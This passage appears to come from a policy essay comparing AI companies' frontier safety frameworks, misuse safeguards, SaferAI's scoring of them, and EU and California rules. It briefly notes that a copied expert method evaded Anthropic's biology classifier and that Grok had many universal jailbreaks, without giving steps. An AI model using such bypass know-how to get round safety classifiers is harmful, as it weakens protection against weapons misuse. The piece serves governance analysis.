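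Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. But since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This is stronger outside scrutiny than OpenAI's optional testing because Anthropic can't veto the request, though it matters only if the Trust uses this power.

The biggest change is to what happens when safeguards fall short. The older policy committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more capable models in some circumstances. Version 3.1 clarifies that the company remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic would have that freedom without any policy, so the clarification gives outsiders no reason to expect a pause.

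The person who led the rewrite defends it in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI and thezvi both make fair points, since a commitment that Anthropic would have abandoned under pressure was worth little, but people who had believed in it were still misled.

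### Google DeepMind's test

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the cyberattack threshold when it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Because "sufficient" and "severe" are vague, the company mostly decides whether a model has reached the threshold.

When a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, which one of its governance bodies must find adequate before general release. The company's framework also provides for an assessment of the "effectiveness and limitations of mitigations". But it lists only safeguards that the company's response "may include", so an outsider can't predict which ones the company will use.

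*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found no process in this framework for outsiders to verify that misuse safeguards are sufficient. The paper also rated the framework lower than OpenAI's and Anthropic's older policy on its commitment to stop if safeguards fail. The framework's strength is its reasoning connecting dangers to protections, particularly against model theft, where it refers to published security levels.

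### An applied decision: CB-1 but not CB-2

Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show how much can depend on the capability decision. CB-1 covers help for people with basic technical training who want to make known types of weapon, while CB-2 covers novel weapons. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2. It acknowledged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

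At CB-1, Anthropic needs safeguards that stop people from getting help with known weapons. For the public, these are mainly Fable 5's biology and chemistry classifiers. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic has to rely more on carefully choosing who can use it.

The best public evidence for this kind of classifier comes from tests of earlier versions. Anthropic's bounties are fairly good evidence that a novice working alone would struggle. They are much weaker evidence about a novice who can copy an expert's method, such as the method that later evaded the company's biology classifier.

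If Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 at CB-2, the same evidence would have been even less convincing, because a well-resourced team can hire experts who find bypasses that bounty participants miss. The capability decision therefore also determines which attackers the safeguards have to stop. If Anthropic underestimates a model's capability, it may accept safeguards that are strong enough to stop novices but not the people the model helps.

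Anthropic had also changed the novel-weapons threshold two weeks before it released the models. Version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May, revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The change may well have been an improvement, since testing a strong model is a good way to find out that a threshold measures the wrong thing. Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the policy, so readers can compare the wording. A company can best answer any suspicion that it moved a threshold to suit a model by reporting the result under both versions.

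### What SaferAI found missing

In a study from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, Stelling and colleagues turned practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation into 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risk. Two researchers scored the twelve frameworks on each criterion from 0% to 100%, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

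Anthropic scored highest, with 34% for version 2.2 of its policy, and OpenAI was second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The results on misuse safeguards are more informative than the totals:

| What a framework should contain | Highest score | Companies with that score |
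|---|---:|---|
| A description of what misuse safeguards must achieve | 75% | OpenAI |
| A measurable target for them | 10% or less | – |
| Proof that they meet the target | 25% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Outside verification that they suffice | 25% | OpenAI, G42 |
| Reasons to think that meeting the targets keeps risk acceptable | 50% | Google DeepMind |
| A commitment to stop if safeguards fall short | 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI |

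Stelling and colleagues mainly criticize companies for leaving "sufficient" undefined. They want each company to state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and then explain why its safeguards keep risk below that level. To use invented numbers, a company might accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that its model enables an attack killing 1,000 people. None of the twelve companies has published such a limit. Without one, a company can call any remaining risk acceptable after seeing the test results.

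The scores are limited because Stelling and colleagues rated only what companies wrote, and checked whether a process existed without judging its quality. A company with strong safeguards but a short document would score badly. Another limit is that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The case of xAI, the maker of Grok, shows why a number in a framework isn't enough. Unusually, the company defined catastrophic misuse numerically, as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But it scored only 5% for reducing risk, and in FAR.AI's later test Grok 4.5 had by far the most universal jailbreaks. xAI's draft framework also included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had cyber abilities above those thresholds, and xAI's final framework, released the following month, omitted the thresholds.

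### What the EU requires

A company can't easily drop a legal requirement. The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and they can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. The Code's chapter on safety and security covers the same topics as the companies' frameworks, but sets more conditions on the argument that safeguards suffice.

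Under the Code, safeguards must be robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaking, given how the company releases its model. The company must test each safeguard, and do so more thoroughly the more its claim of acceptable risk depends on that safeguard. This is a good rule. A company that says its model is too weak to help with weapons needs little evidence about its classifiers. Anthropic needed a great deal for Fable 5 because the model's safety in cyber depended heavily on them.

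The company must also define measurable tiers of risk in advance, include a safety margin, and go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Before release, it sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this conclusion and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For a misuse safeguard, one such condition might be a universal jailbreak that the company can't fix within a month. The Code generally requires independent evaluators, except when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

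The Code sets no maximum jailbreak rate or minimum recall. Companies choose their own tiers and decide what risk is acceptable, but they must justify both to a regulator that can reject their reasoning. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

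OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, describes how the company's practices meet the EU rules and California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so a finding under one does not necessarily hold under the other.

California relies mainly on companies' own promises. Large developers must publish a framework, and Stelling and colleagues report that the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, though the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be about $600 million.

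The California approach could also encourage vague frameworks. The state can check whether a company kept a promise that its monitor would catch 95% of harmful test cases, but it would find it much harder to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" monitoring. Regulators can counter this by requiring certain measurements, as the EU's Code partly does, instead of punishing only companies that volunteer them.

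### Fixed numbers or case-by-case judgement

The best argument for fixed requirements is that outsiders and the company's own staff can check them. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its first policy and reported that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late. Nobody could have identified that lapse if the policy had called for evaluations "at appropriate intervals". Fixed requirements also make it obvious when a company weakens them. Anthropic later extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed tests, and readers could judge that reason.

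Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations with a safety buffer, so that they would warn the company before a model trained with six times as much effective computing power became dangerous. In the same review, the company found that one area's evaluations were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence anyway. The sixfold figure was precise, but it was of little use because nobody could reliably measure whether the company had met it.

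A limit on jailbreaks would have a similar problem. Stelling and colleagues give a success rate below 1% as an example of a measurable target. About 300 failed attempts in a row would support this claim with 95% confidence, but only for the kind of attack tested, as with FAR.AI's test. A useful standard would therefore have to specify who the attackers are, how long they have and whether they can adapt.

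Judgement can take all of this into account, along with a model's benefits, the attackers a company expects and the alternatives those attackers have. But the people who judge usually work for the company that wants to release the model, and a vague standard gives them little basis for resisting pressure. The companies' own Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that terms such as "significant" uplift leave developers to exercise judgement and make their standards harder to compare.

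The better solution is to set numerical requirements for what companies can measure and control, and to use judgement for the rest. A regulator could require blocking classifiers to run on every route to a model, which would have made Anthropic's eleven-month gap a clear violation. It could also set a minimum number of hours for independent red teaming and a deadline for fixing universal jailbreaks. These rules wouldn't prove that the remaining risk is acceptable. To judge that, the company could write down before testing which results would stop a release, and have an outsider check whether it followed its own criteria.

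Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that on the anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability thresholds, with developers having to show "sufficient safeguards" before passing each one. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This would give every company the same trigger, an improvement on twelve different ones. But perplexity measures general ability, so a model could become much better at helping with weapons without a matching change in perplexity. Someone would also still have to decide what "sufficient" means.
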